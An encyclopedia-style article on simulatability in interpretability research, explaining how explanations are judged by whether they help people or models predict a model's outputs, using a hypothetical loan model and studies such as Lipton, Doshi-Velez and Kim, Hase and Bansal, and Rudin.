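# Simulatability: judging explanations by whether they let someone predict the model

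## Models, explanations and the idea of predicting a model

Simulatability is a concept from interpretability research, which tries to make trained machine learning models understandable to people. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this observer the simulator, which can be a person or a second model. Judged by simulatability, an explanation is good if a simulator predicts the model better with it than without it. Researchers have tested many kinds of explanations this way, from scores attached to single words to the explanations that language models write about their own answers.

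### What the simulator has to predict

A trained model, for this purpose, is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A learning algorithm derives the rule from examples. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning in a Nutshell for Software Engineers* compares this to a compiler producing a program from source code. Its example model for detecting fraudulent card payments consists of two nested if-then-else statements, with one threshold for how risky the payment terminal is and another for the amount. A neural network also turns inputs into outputs, but its rule consists of multiplications by learned numbers, and one prediction can take millions of them. According to Molnar's *Methods Overview*, people have no chance of following the exact route from input to output.

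A hypothetical bank uses such a network for loan decisions. The network's inputs are an applicant's income, debts, late payments, years in the current job and postcode, and its output is "approve" or "reject". Most of what follows uses this example, with invented numbers.

Each applicant has a correct label, which is whether they would repay, and the model's output usually matches it. When the network approves someone who goes on to default, the simulator still has to predict "approve". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define forward simulation as a task in which a person sees an explanation and an input and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output". *InterroLang* (2023), a study of explanations delivered through dialogue, scored its participants the same way, counting a guess as right if it matched the model's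 prediction, even where the model had misclassified the item.

Hase and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly graded written explanations by how closely their wording resembled what a human would write. Suppose the correct answer is A and the model answers B. An explanation that argues for A will look more like the human one and earn a higher grade than one that argues for B. But someone who relied on the explanation for A to predict the model's answer would be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, similarly argue that a model's incorrect predictions should be as open to interpretation as its correct ones, and that grading against correct labels brings in people's ideas of what the model ought to do.

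### Kinds of explanation

For example, the model rejects an applicant with two late payments in the past year and debts equal to half her income. A reader might see the following explanation.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| The model itself, shown in full (possible only if it is a small tree) | Reject if there are two or more late payments, or if debt exceeds 40% of income; otherwise approve. |
| Feature attribution | Late payments −0.6, debt −0.3, income +0.1, years in job +0.1 |
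| Concepts | An internal pattern labelled "behind on bills" is strongly active and counts towards rejection. |
| Example cases | The three past applicants most similar to her by the model's own measure, all rejected |
| Free-text rationale | Two recent late payments suggest that she would struggle to repay. |
| Chain of thought, written before the answer | Her income is steady. But two payments came late and the debt is high. So the answer is: reject. |
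| Post-hoc self-explanation, written after the answer | I rejected her because of the late payments; without them I would have approved the loan. |

Feature attributions give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The crudest method is to delete a feature and measure how much the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, generates many slightly altered versions of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, whose weights serve as the explanation. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the prediction among the features according to what each adds in combination with the others. When the input is text, the features are words, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls these attributions highlight explanations. In Sun's example, a fact-checking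 model has to verify a claim about the Rodney King riots, and the words with the highest scores might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

Concept explanations map a network's internal computations to ideas that a person can recognise, and usually present each idea as a few words. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how much the quality of these explanations can vary. For a model that sorts short biographies by profession, one method explained the class "dentist" with a concept displayed as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Another method produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counts against the class, from which most readers would learn little about dentists.

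Example cases explain a prediction by resemblance. A model might classify a tumour as malignant, for instance, because by the model's measure it closely resembles the example tumours. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that typical cases alone rarely convey a complicated set of data, and that readers also need "criticisms", cases that the typical ones fail to represent.

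The explanations in the last three rows of the table are all written in ordinary sentences, but they differ in who writes the text and when. A free-text rationale can come from any source. In one early system, a first model chose the moves in a game and a second, trained on explanations by human players, described a strategy, but nothing ensured that the second model's text reflected the first model's reasons. A self-explanation comes from the explained model itself, which in practice means a language model. If it is post-hoc, the model writes it after the answer is fixed and with access to that answer. A chain of thought comes first, and the model then produces its answer with the reasoning text as part of the input. Sun notes that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to get better answers, and their use as explanations was a by-product. How far a given answer depends on the text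 before it remains an open question.

Some of these explanations are global and describe the model's behaviour in general, while others are local and explain one decision. A printed decision tree is global. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of a local explanation is the reason for rejecting a particular loan application. Attributions and rationales are normally local, so a simulator must generalise from them to predict the model's decision on the next application.

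An explanation can be good even if the model it describes is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to describe themselves consistently, describes a hypothetical model that explains itself by saying "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This is a poor safety policy, because the model will refuse some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. But if the explanation is true, it is an excellent one, because anyone who reads it can predict which requests those will be.

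### Seventy without the explanation, eighty-five with it

Suppose that a reader has to predict the loan model's decisions on 100 new applicants. The reader first looks through some past applicants together with the model's decisions on them, then writes down 100 predictions and gets 70 right. Next the reader goes back to the same past applicants, now with an explanation beside each decision, and predicts the 100 again. This time 85 are right. The simulation gain is the difference:

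gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it = 85% − 70% = 15 percentage points

The person sees explanations for the past applicants but not for the 100 in the test, because an explanation of a test decision could give the decision away. For the same reason, *ConSim* (2025), a procedure for testing concept explanations, has a learning phase with explanations and then an evaluation phase without them.

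The bank could have concluded very little about the explanations from the 85% alone. If the model approved 85 of these 100 applicants, someone could score 85 by writing "approve" every time without reading an application. An experienced loan officer might also score 85 without the explanations if the model is good at its job, because the officer's and the model's decisions would both track who is likely to repay. And if the reader had scored 90 before seeing the explanations, a score of 85 afterwards would mean that the explanations made the reader's predictions worse.

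Poché and colleagues used language models as simulators and, in one condition, told them only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the explained model's behaviour. The simulators still scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, because the explained model was wrong on half the test items.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, guarded against both problems in tests with students. They measured accuracy before and after the explanations, and they balanced the items by whether the model was correct, so that knowing the true answer didn't help. One of their models predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students predicted its outputs correctly 70.74% of the time, close to the invented reader's 70%. LIME explanations added 11.25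 points, and a composite of four methods added 0.33. The final accuracies would have been roughly 82% and 71%, and reporting only those would have made the composite look passable even though it added almost nothing. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain was plus or minus 8.83 points, so the true gain could plausibly be 3 points or 20.

Researchers also use this subtraction to study language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, run their experiment in two phases so that they can make it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the same formula to the self-explanations of 18 models and find gains between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Their simulators are other language models, and their questions include whether a described patient has heart disease. The 15-point gain in the invented example is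 larger than any of these.

A gain is also a net figure. Hase and colleagues write it item by item, which brings this out. Let *c* be 1 if the simulator predicts an item correctly and 0 if not. Then over *N* items

gain = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* with explanation − *c* without explanation)

and each applicant contributes +1, 0 or −1. The loan reader's 15 points could come from 15 corrected predictions and no new mistakes. They could equally come from 20 corrected and 5 spoiled, where the explanation talked the reader out of a right answer. A bank that cared about those 5 would have to look below the average.

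### A property of the model, or an effect of the explanation

"Simulatability" has two uses, and papers do not always specify which one they mean. In the older use, it is a property of a model and need not involve an explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes it as whether a person could take the inputs and the learned parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Slack and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had people do this with actual models and found that the time they took rose with the number of operations. In the newer use, simulatability is an effect of an explanation, measured by the change in someone's predictions of the model. "Simulation gain" is a less confusing name for this effect.

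A model can be simulatable in one sense and not the other. Nobody can work through the loan network by hand, so it is not simulatable in the first sense, yet the explanations improved people's predictions of it by 15 points. The two-condition tree from the table is simulatable in the first sense, but a feature attribution can add nothing, because a patient reader who has the tree will already get all 100 applicants right.

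Hase and Bansal's definition falls somewhere between the two uses. They call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs", which requires successful prediction but doesn't specify how the person achieves it. A network of any size would pass if it approved everybody. Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework makes the two uses easier to reconcile, because they want a test that works equally well whether the explanation is the model itself or an interpretation added afterwards. In that framework, the printed tree is another explanation to score. If a reader correctly predicts the model's decisions for 70 applicants without the tree and 100 with it, the tree's gain is 30 points.

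Two further terms describe explanations without mentioning prediction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg criticise many researchers for conflating the two. Suppose the loan model relies heavily on postcode, while its explanations mention only late payments. A loan officer would find them convincing, but they would be unfaithful, and a reader who believed them would mispredict the model's decisions on applicants with clean records who live in postcodes it marks down. Sun adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve a concrete goal, such as predicting the model's behaviour.

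## Simulatability as a property of a whole model

Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* partly to object that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Whether linear models were more interpretable than neural networks, for example, depended on the meaning chosen. Lipton used "transparency" for the group of meanings that concern how a model works, rather than what someone can say about it afterwards. He distinguished transparency of the whole model (simulatability), of its parts (decomposability) and of the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency).

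A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. A tree node that tests whether an applicant has two or more late payments easily meets this standard. Lipton warned that the weights of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, can seem to meet it but are fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Algorithmic transparency concerns what one can prove about a model's training. For linear models, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep networks, and added that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

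In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once", which for Lipton means working through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A linear model passes this test with five non-zero weights but fails with five thousand, although the mathematics is the same. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that people could only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude.

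### A large tree with short paths

For decision trees, the strict definition leaves open how much of the model the person has to go through. Suppose that the bank replaces its loan network with a tree that asks 12 yes-or-no questions about each applicant, and that each answer determines which question comes next. There is one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third ones, and so on. The whole tree contains

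1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹¹ = 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 questions

and 4,096 endpoints marked "approve" or "reject", which makes 8,191 nodes. At five seconds a question, a loan officer can work out the decision on one applicant in a minute. Reading all the questions would take almost six hours, and the officer would have forgotten most of them by the end.

Lipton therefore suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. The bank's tree is simulatable only in the second sense. The two subtypes rarely differ for a linear model, because every prediction uses every weight. Which subtype matters to the officer depends on the question. The 12 steps are enough to check that the tree rejects a particular applicant. But to find out whether two applicants who differ only in postcode could ever get different decisions, the officer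 also has to examine the rest of the tree.

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, such as one with two inputs and one hidden layer of three units, which has only 13 learned numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim later raised the same doubt, asking whether all models in the supposedly interpretable classes are equally interpretable.

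### Definitions that leave out the calculation

In the same year as Lipton, Kim and colleagues defined interpretability without referring to calculation. They called a method interpretable if its users could "correctly and efficiently" predict its output. In their pilot study, participants saw two groups of images and had to assign a new image to one of them, while the researchers recorded accuracy and minutes per question. Only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so later researchers have found the definition more useful than the result. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives a graded version of the definition, "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result".

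Data mining researchers had already been testing something similar, which they called comprehensibility. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had people answer questions using models in different formats. People did best with decision tables, which show combinations of conditions in a grid with the outcome for each. The same decisions can often be written as a table, a tree or a list of rules, so how easy a model is to follow depends partly on its layout.

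A model's size is a poor substitute for such tests. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver et al., 2016) notes that most learning algorithms ignore comprehensibility and that the rest usually equate it with low complexity. It cites Freitas's 2014 list of this practice's drawbacks and warns that the practice could produce over-simple models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. Even when two models are the same size, people find a few long rules harder to understand than a larger number of short ones. They also struggle more with a model that contradicts what they already know about the subject.

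### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested Lipton's definition almost literally in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full attempt. Each person ran three models by hand: a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts its total into a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". For the logistic regression and the neural network, participants filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. The inputs were letters with numbers attached, so nobody could guess the output from knowledge of the world.

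Next, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked participants what the model would output now. They could see their earlier calculations but got no blank worksheet for new ones. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half the changes flipped the output, so guessing would score about 50% on either question.

| Model | Ran it correctly | Right about the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
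| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so participants showed no sign of knowing what the network would do if the input changed a little, even though they could run it better than chance when a worksheet led them through it. This is some evidence that a person can carry out every step of a model's calculation and still be unable to predict the model, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily because the gap between 60% and 54% is small.

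To compare models of different kinds, Slack and colleagues counted the operations each takes for a given input. In a tree, each question takes three operations (looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, making the comparison), and two more come at the end. In one of their trees, an input that reached an endpoint after five questions therefore took 17 operations, and one that needed ten questions took 32. People's accuracy on trees fell as the count rose, while the other two models showed no clear trend. Lage and colleagues had earlier tested 900 people on sets of if-then rules and found that complexity slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate.

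Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and some spent more than 30 minutes on one. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models above about 100 operations, but only networks were that large in their study, so something else about networks could be the cause. The bank's 12-question tree needs 3 × 12 + 2 = 38 operations, well below that level. A tree 32 questions deep could have more than four billion endpoints and still need only 98 operations. An operation count therefore measures the number of steps in one prediction, not the size of the model.

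### Predicting a price and noticing a wrong one

If people can predict a model, one would hope that they can also tell when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two features:

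price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One version of the model predicted a price of $840,000 for a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet. The other version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients, and others saw only the model's output. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so only the presentation differed.

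In the first experiment, 1,250 people went through ten training apartments and then twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the real one, and then estimated the sale price themselves. As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula came closest to the model's predictions. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than those who saw none. Eight multiplications can be done on paper, but seeing the coefficients apparently made prediction harder for people estimating in their heads.

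The last two apartments were included because the model overpriced them. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000. Here too, people who saw the coefficients made larger errors than those who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

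Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes. The coefficients might distract people from the apartment's odd layout. Alternatively, people who could simulate the model might anchor on the inflated price they had just predicted it would give, while the others started from a lower number because they wrongly expected the model to account for the layout. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and the harm from visible coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, participants didn't predict the model's price, and the harm returned, so anchoring on one's own prediction can't be the whole explanation. When a message warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the coefficients no longer made a detectable difference, which fits the distraction explanation.

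The participants were laypeople doing a short paid task, whereas the researchers did benefit from seeing the model. They saw from its coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design test apartments that it would misprice. A visible model can help someone look for its failures, even if it distracts someone trying to price an apartment.

### Whether a simulatable model can outdo a person

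Lipton worried that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum essay, turns this into an objection to the strict definition. A person who can step through a model's procedure in reasonable time can do the task as well as the model, so a simulatable model cannot perform above human level. The essay's example is Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that picks a move in a game by exploring many possible continuations. Programmers understand how it works, but it fails the definition because nobody could carry it out by hand during a game.

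The essay proposes a weaker requirement called theory simulatability. After studying the algorithm for a few hours, a person must be able to run it without the source, using pen and blank paper and taking as long as they need. Tree search passes, while a large network fails because nobody can memorise its weights. A commenter on the essay objected that a large decision tree fails for the same reason. The bank's 4,095 questions would indeed be too many to memorise.

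Another commenter disputed the premise that a simulatable model can't be superhuman, since training might discover a very simple rule that people had missed but could easily follow. The apartment formula is a modest example. It takes a minute with a pencil, and its predictions for ordinary apartments were more accurate than the participants' own estimates. The strict definition limits the number of steps in a procedure, so it allows short procedures that nobody had thought of but excludes tasks that no short procedure can solve.

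Another reply is that predicting a model doesn't require repeating its calculation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) counts people as understanding a model's rules if the rules they have inferred let them predict its output correctly. A loan officer who notices that a network rejects nearly everyone with two recent late payments can predict some of its decisions without doing its calculations. On this view, a network of any size can be at least partly simulatable, and tests of post-hoc explanations depend on that.

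Predicting a model from an inferred rule is less certain than stepping correctly through its calculation, which yields the right output for any input. The rule has an error rate, which may be much higher on unfamiliar inputs. Allowing inferred rules also doesn't fully answer the objection that human abilities are limited. Someone who could predict every move of a superhuman chess program could play as well as the program by making the predicted moves. Without a short rule or a computer to help, people can only hope to predict such a program approximately.

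### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in areas such as bail, parole and medicine, people should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. Rudin doesn't equate interpretability with simulatability and thinks the right constraints vary by field, but the main examples of interpretable models include short rule lists and sparse models.

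Rudin argues against explaining a model with a separate one. Suppose the bank explains its network with a simpler second model. If the two always agree, the bank can use the simpler one instead of the network. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and no applicant can tell whether hers is wrong. Even close agreement may mislead. Many models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of their predictions from race, and would then give a false account of how they work.

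This argument is strongest against explanations meant to replace the model everywhere. A claim about a single decision, such as "without the late payments the network would have approved this loan", can be exactly true even if it tells the reader almost nothing about the network's other decisions. An explanation that raised a reader's accuracy in predicting the model from 70% to 90% would also be valuable for many purposes. Rudin's standard is higher because a mistake about parole can keep someone in prison.

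Much then depends on whether interpretable models cost accuracy. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, say that constraining a model's form can lower its accuracy, and recommend doing so when the underlying relationship is fairly simple. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and offers COMPAS as evidence. This commercial tool, which American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, takes more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a machine-learned list of three rules predicts equally well. It predicts an arrest within two years for

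- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everybody else. A judge can apply it in seconds and can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores this too, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know it. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of entries, then about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

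Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped far more, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data. Ages, prior offences and repair records each mean something on their own, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that researchers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

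## Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework: simulation as a test of explanations

The claim that a short rule list is more interpretable than a neural network is a claim about people, and researchers can test it. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers usually supported such claims in one of two weaker ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then designed algorithms to find the best model in that class. Both relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

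Doshi-Velez and Kim saw some value in this intuition because it comes from people, who are the right judges. But it can't settle whether a model that uses few features is more interpretable than one that uses few example cases, or whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same kind of explanation.

### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that many systems, such as those for postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, do their job without explaining anything. In such cases, either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied and tested the system so thoroughly that they trust it even if it is imperfect. They argue that interpretability is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete and leaves out something people care about.

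The bank, for example, trained its loan model to predict repayment but also wants it to be fair, and nobody has written down everything that fairness requires. The model could predict repayment well and still treat applicants from some postcodes in a way the bank would find unacceptable. In another of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a clinical system chooses treatments that control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to them.

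Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and take that into account. Similarly, a bank with records of only 500 past applicants can calculate a margin of error for its model's accuracy, but it can't calculate one for a requirement it forgot to state.

The next premise is that explanations can reveal the effects of such gaps. If an explanation shows that postcode counted heavily against an applicant, the bank can object even if it never thought to forbid using postcode that way. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to expose gaps. Researchers who have a formal definition of privacy or fairness can work on that problem directly, without interpretability.

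This argument gives explanations a purpose, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation serves it. An explanation that left out postcode, for example, would hide the gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore conclude that a claim of interpretability needs evidence, and that the evidence should match the claim. A researcher who says that a method helps doctors should test it on doctors, or at least on a closely related task.

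### Three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who would use the system, often experts | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople | A simplified task | People use different explanations under severe time pressure, to show which kind they understand best |
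| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A calculation stands in for human judgement | A researcher shows that a new method produces sparser models than older ones |

For the first level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write, such as a program's homework hints with a teacher's. The third level requires the fewest resources, but it depends on the other two. Sparsity, for example, is good evidence only if someone has already shown that sparser models are easier for people to use. They also allow calculations instead of experiments when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

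One such stand-in is how accurately an explanation marks the part of the input that the decision depends on. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people jagged curves. A simulated AI had labelled each curve A or B, depending on whether one particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. A highlight was supposed to mark this stretch, but for some participants the researchers shifted it partly to one side. Everyone predicted the labels of 20 curves with feedback and then 20 without.

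When the highlight fully covered the right stretch, people predicted 69% of the labels correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They got 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% overlap, and 52.5% with 55% overlap. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but the researchers could rule out a difference of ten points or more between the bottom two. A developer who raised a method's overlap from 55% to 70% would therefore report a much better score, though the explanations would hardly be more useful to these people. Even with perfect highlights, some participants scored close to chance.

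### The three tasks in their original wording

Simulation belongs to the middle level. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a way to judge an explanation without a specific end-goal, and suggested three experiments:

- **Binary forced choice.** People see pairs of explanations and "must choose the one that they find of higher quality".
- **Forward simulation.** People get an input together with an explanation and "must correctly simulate the model's output", even where that output is wrong.
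- **Counterfactual simulation.** People see an explanation, an input and an output, and say "what must be changed to change the method's prediction to a desired output".

In the loan example, an officer given a forced choice would pick whether the feature attribution or the written rationale better explains a rejection. This measures which explanation the officer finds convincing, regardless of how the model actually behaves. In forward simulation, the officer would predict whether the model approves the applicant. In counterfactual simulation, the officer would say what change would turn the applicant's rejection into an approval, such as a clean payment record. Most later researchers instead show people a changed input and ask them to predict the output.

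Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, describe a questionnaire that keeps Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the simulation tasks. It tests explanations of a neural network for detecting students who are "gaming the system", or exploiting tutoring software to get through exercises without learning. Participants see a grid of which features were present in five consecutive student actions, along with the patterns the network has learned to detect. In the forward task, they say whether the network would flag these actions. In the counterfactual task, they pick from a list the one change that would alter its output, such as adding feature 7 to the second action.

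Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that a participant can succeed at both tasks by matching the squares in one grid to the squares in another, without understanding what the model is for. This is a problem for the argument from incompleteness. A person could score 100% on a simulation test in which every feature was an anonymous number, but to notice that a loan model treats postcodes unfairly, they would have to know what a postcode is and why it might matter.

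The 2017 paper leaves most of the experimental design open. It contains no formula for scoring the simulation tasks, no comparison with people who predict without an explanation, and no experiment. Hase and Bansal later pointed out that many explanations make the forward task, as originally worded, trivial. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees the explanation for a test item can read off the answer.

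### Finding the intruder

Doshi-Velez and Kim give only one existing experiment as an example of forward simulation, and it comes from research on topic models. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents, and it describes each document as a mixture of these groups, or topics. No one specifies the topics in advance, so there is no correct answer to check them against.

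Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised two tests of whether people could make sense of the results. In the first, word intrusion, they took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so that it wouldn't stand out merely by being rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. In their illustration, most people can find the intruder among "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", while "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" leaves them guessing. The score for a topic, called model precision, is

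model precision = number of people who pick the planted word ÷ number of people asked

In the second test, topic intrusion, people saw a document's title and opening sentences along with four topics, each shown as eight words. The model had given three of these topics a high probability for that document, and people had to pick out the fourth.

Chang and colleagues tried both tests on three kinds of topic model, using articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. The kind that usually best predicted the words of unseen documents produced the topics people found hardest to understand. Anyone who wanted readable topics would therefore have chosen the wrong model by relying on the standard calculation.

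Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intrusion test as forward simulation because people have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one, but it fits that category only loosely. Chang and colleagues encouraged people to follow their own opinions and not to try to match the model's selections. People can find the apple in a list of animals without knowing anything about the model. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) treats the word intrusion task as a way to assess coherence, meaning whether a set of words brings a recognisable category to mind. If a model consistently put "taxis" among political words, someone who could simulate the model well would learn to expect it there, but in the intrusion test it would only lower the model's score. Topic intrusion is closer to forward simulation, since it has an input (the document), an output (its topics) and something like an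 explanation (the words that describe each topic).

### How the paper became a reference for simulatability

Doshi-Velez and Kim don't use the word "simulatability" in their 2017 paper or cite Lipton, who had defined it a year earlier. But Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that the paper's two simulation tasks test for simulatability.

This reading has since become common. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) cites the 2017 paper for simulatability as a formal criterion, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) attributes "two simulatability operationalisations" to it and to Hase and Bansal. "Formal" is too strong, since the 2017 paper describes each task in only one sentence. Readers can also miss differences between studies that share the citation. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for example, counterfactual simulation still means changing an attribute to get a different prediction.

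### What makes an explanation hard to use

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that researchers could eventually predict which explanations suit which tasks. They imagined a large table with a row for every real task, a column for every method, and the measured performance in each cell. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Researchers could then use statistical analysis to find the hidden factors that make tasks or methods alike, much as a film service predicts what a viewer might enjoy from other viewers' ratings.

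Filling in even one cell takes an experiment in a real application, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed some likely factors that researchers could test more easily on simplified tasks. Tasks may differ in whether the user needs the general pattern or the reason for one decision, what is missing from the problem's definition, how much time the user has, and how much the user already knows. The time available may range from seconds for a doctor at a bedside to days for a scientist looking for patterns in genetic data.

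Doshi-Velez and Kim's central idea about explanations is the cognitive chunk, the basic unit of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature, a concept such as "neurological disorder" that covers many diseases, or a whole example case. Explanations differ in how many chunks they contain, how they combine those chunks and how they present uncertainty. An explanation can also define new chunks in terms of old ones, which Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested can limit how much a person has to process at once.

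The two of them later tested some of these ideas with colleagues. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and didn't take more than five minutes over a single answer. Participants read sets of if-then rules about the meals that aliens like or the medicines they need. The rules were fictional so that nobody could answer from experience. For each set, participants had to

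- choose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules
- check whether a suggested one fitted
- say whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed

The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and how often the same conditions recurred. New concepts slowed people down most, adding about six seconds each, compared with about one second for each extra line. Repeated conditions made no significant difference, although designers of rule-learning algorithms had put effort into avoiding them.

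Naming a concept didn't help either. A loan rule could define "stretched" as having high debt and high rent and then say "reject if stretched", or it could say "reject if debt and rent are both high" each time the condition was needed. In the experiments, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the equivalent of the first version. This counts against the idea that abstractions make rules easier to process, at least for unfamiliar concepts that the reader meets once. A loan officer who used the word "stretched" every day might well be faster with it. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

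The lack of a significant effect on accuracy offers limited reassurance, because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. People were, however, slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to choose a suitable output. The same explanation can therefore look better or worse depending on which simulation task the researcher picks.

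### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Human-grounded tests are useful only if the simplified tasks "maintain the essence of the target application", as Doshi-Velez and Kim put it. They listed how to do this as an open problem. Lage and colleagues found the same trends in tasks about meals and about medicines, but both tasks were puzzles about aliens. They left connecting such puzzles to finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model for future work.

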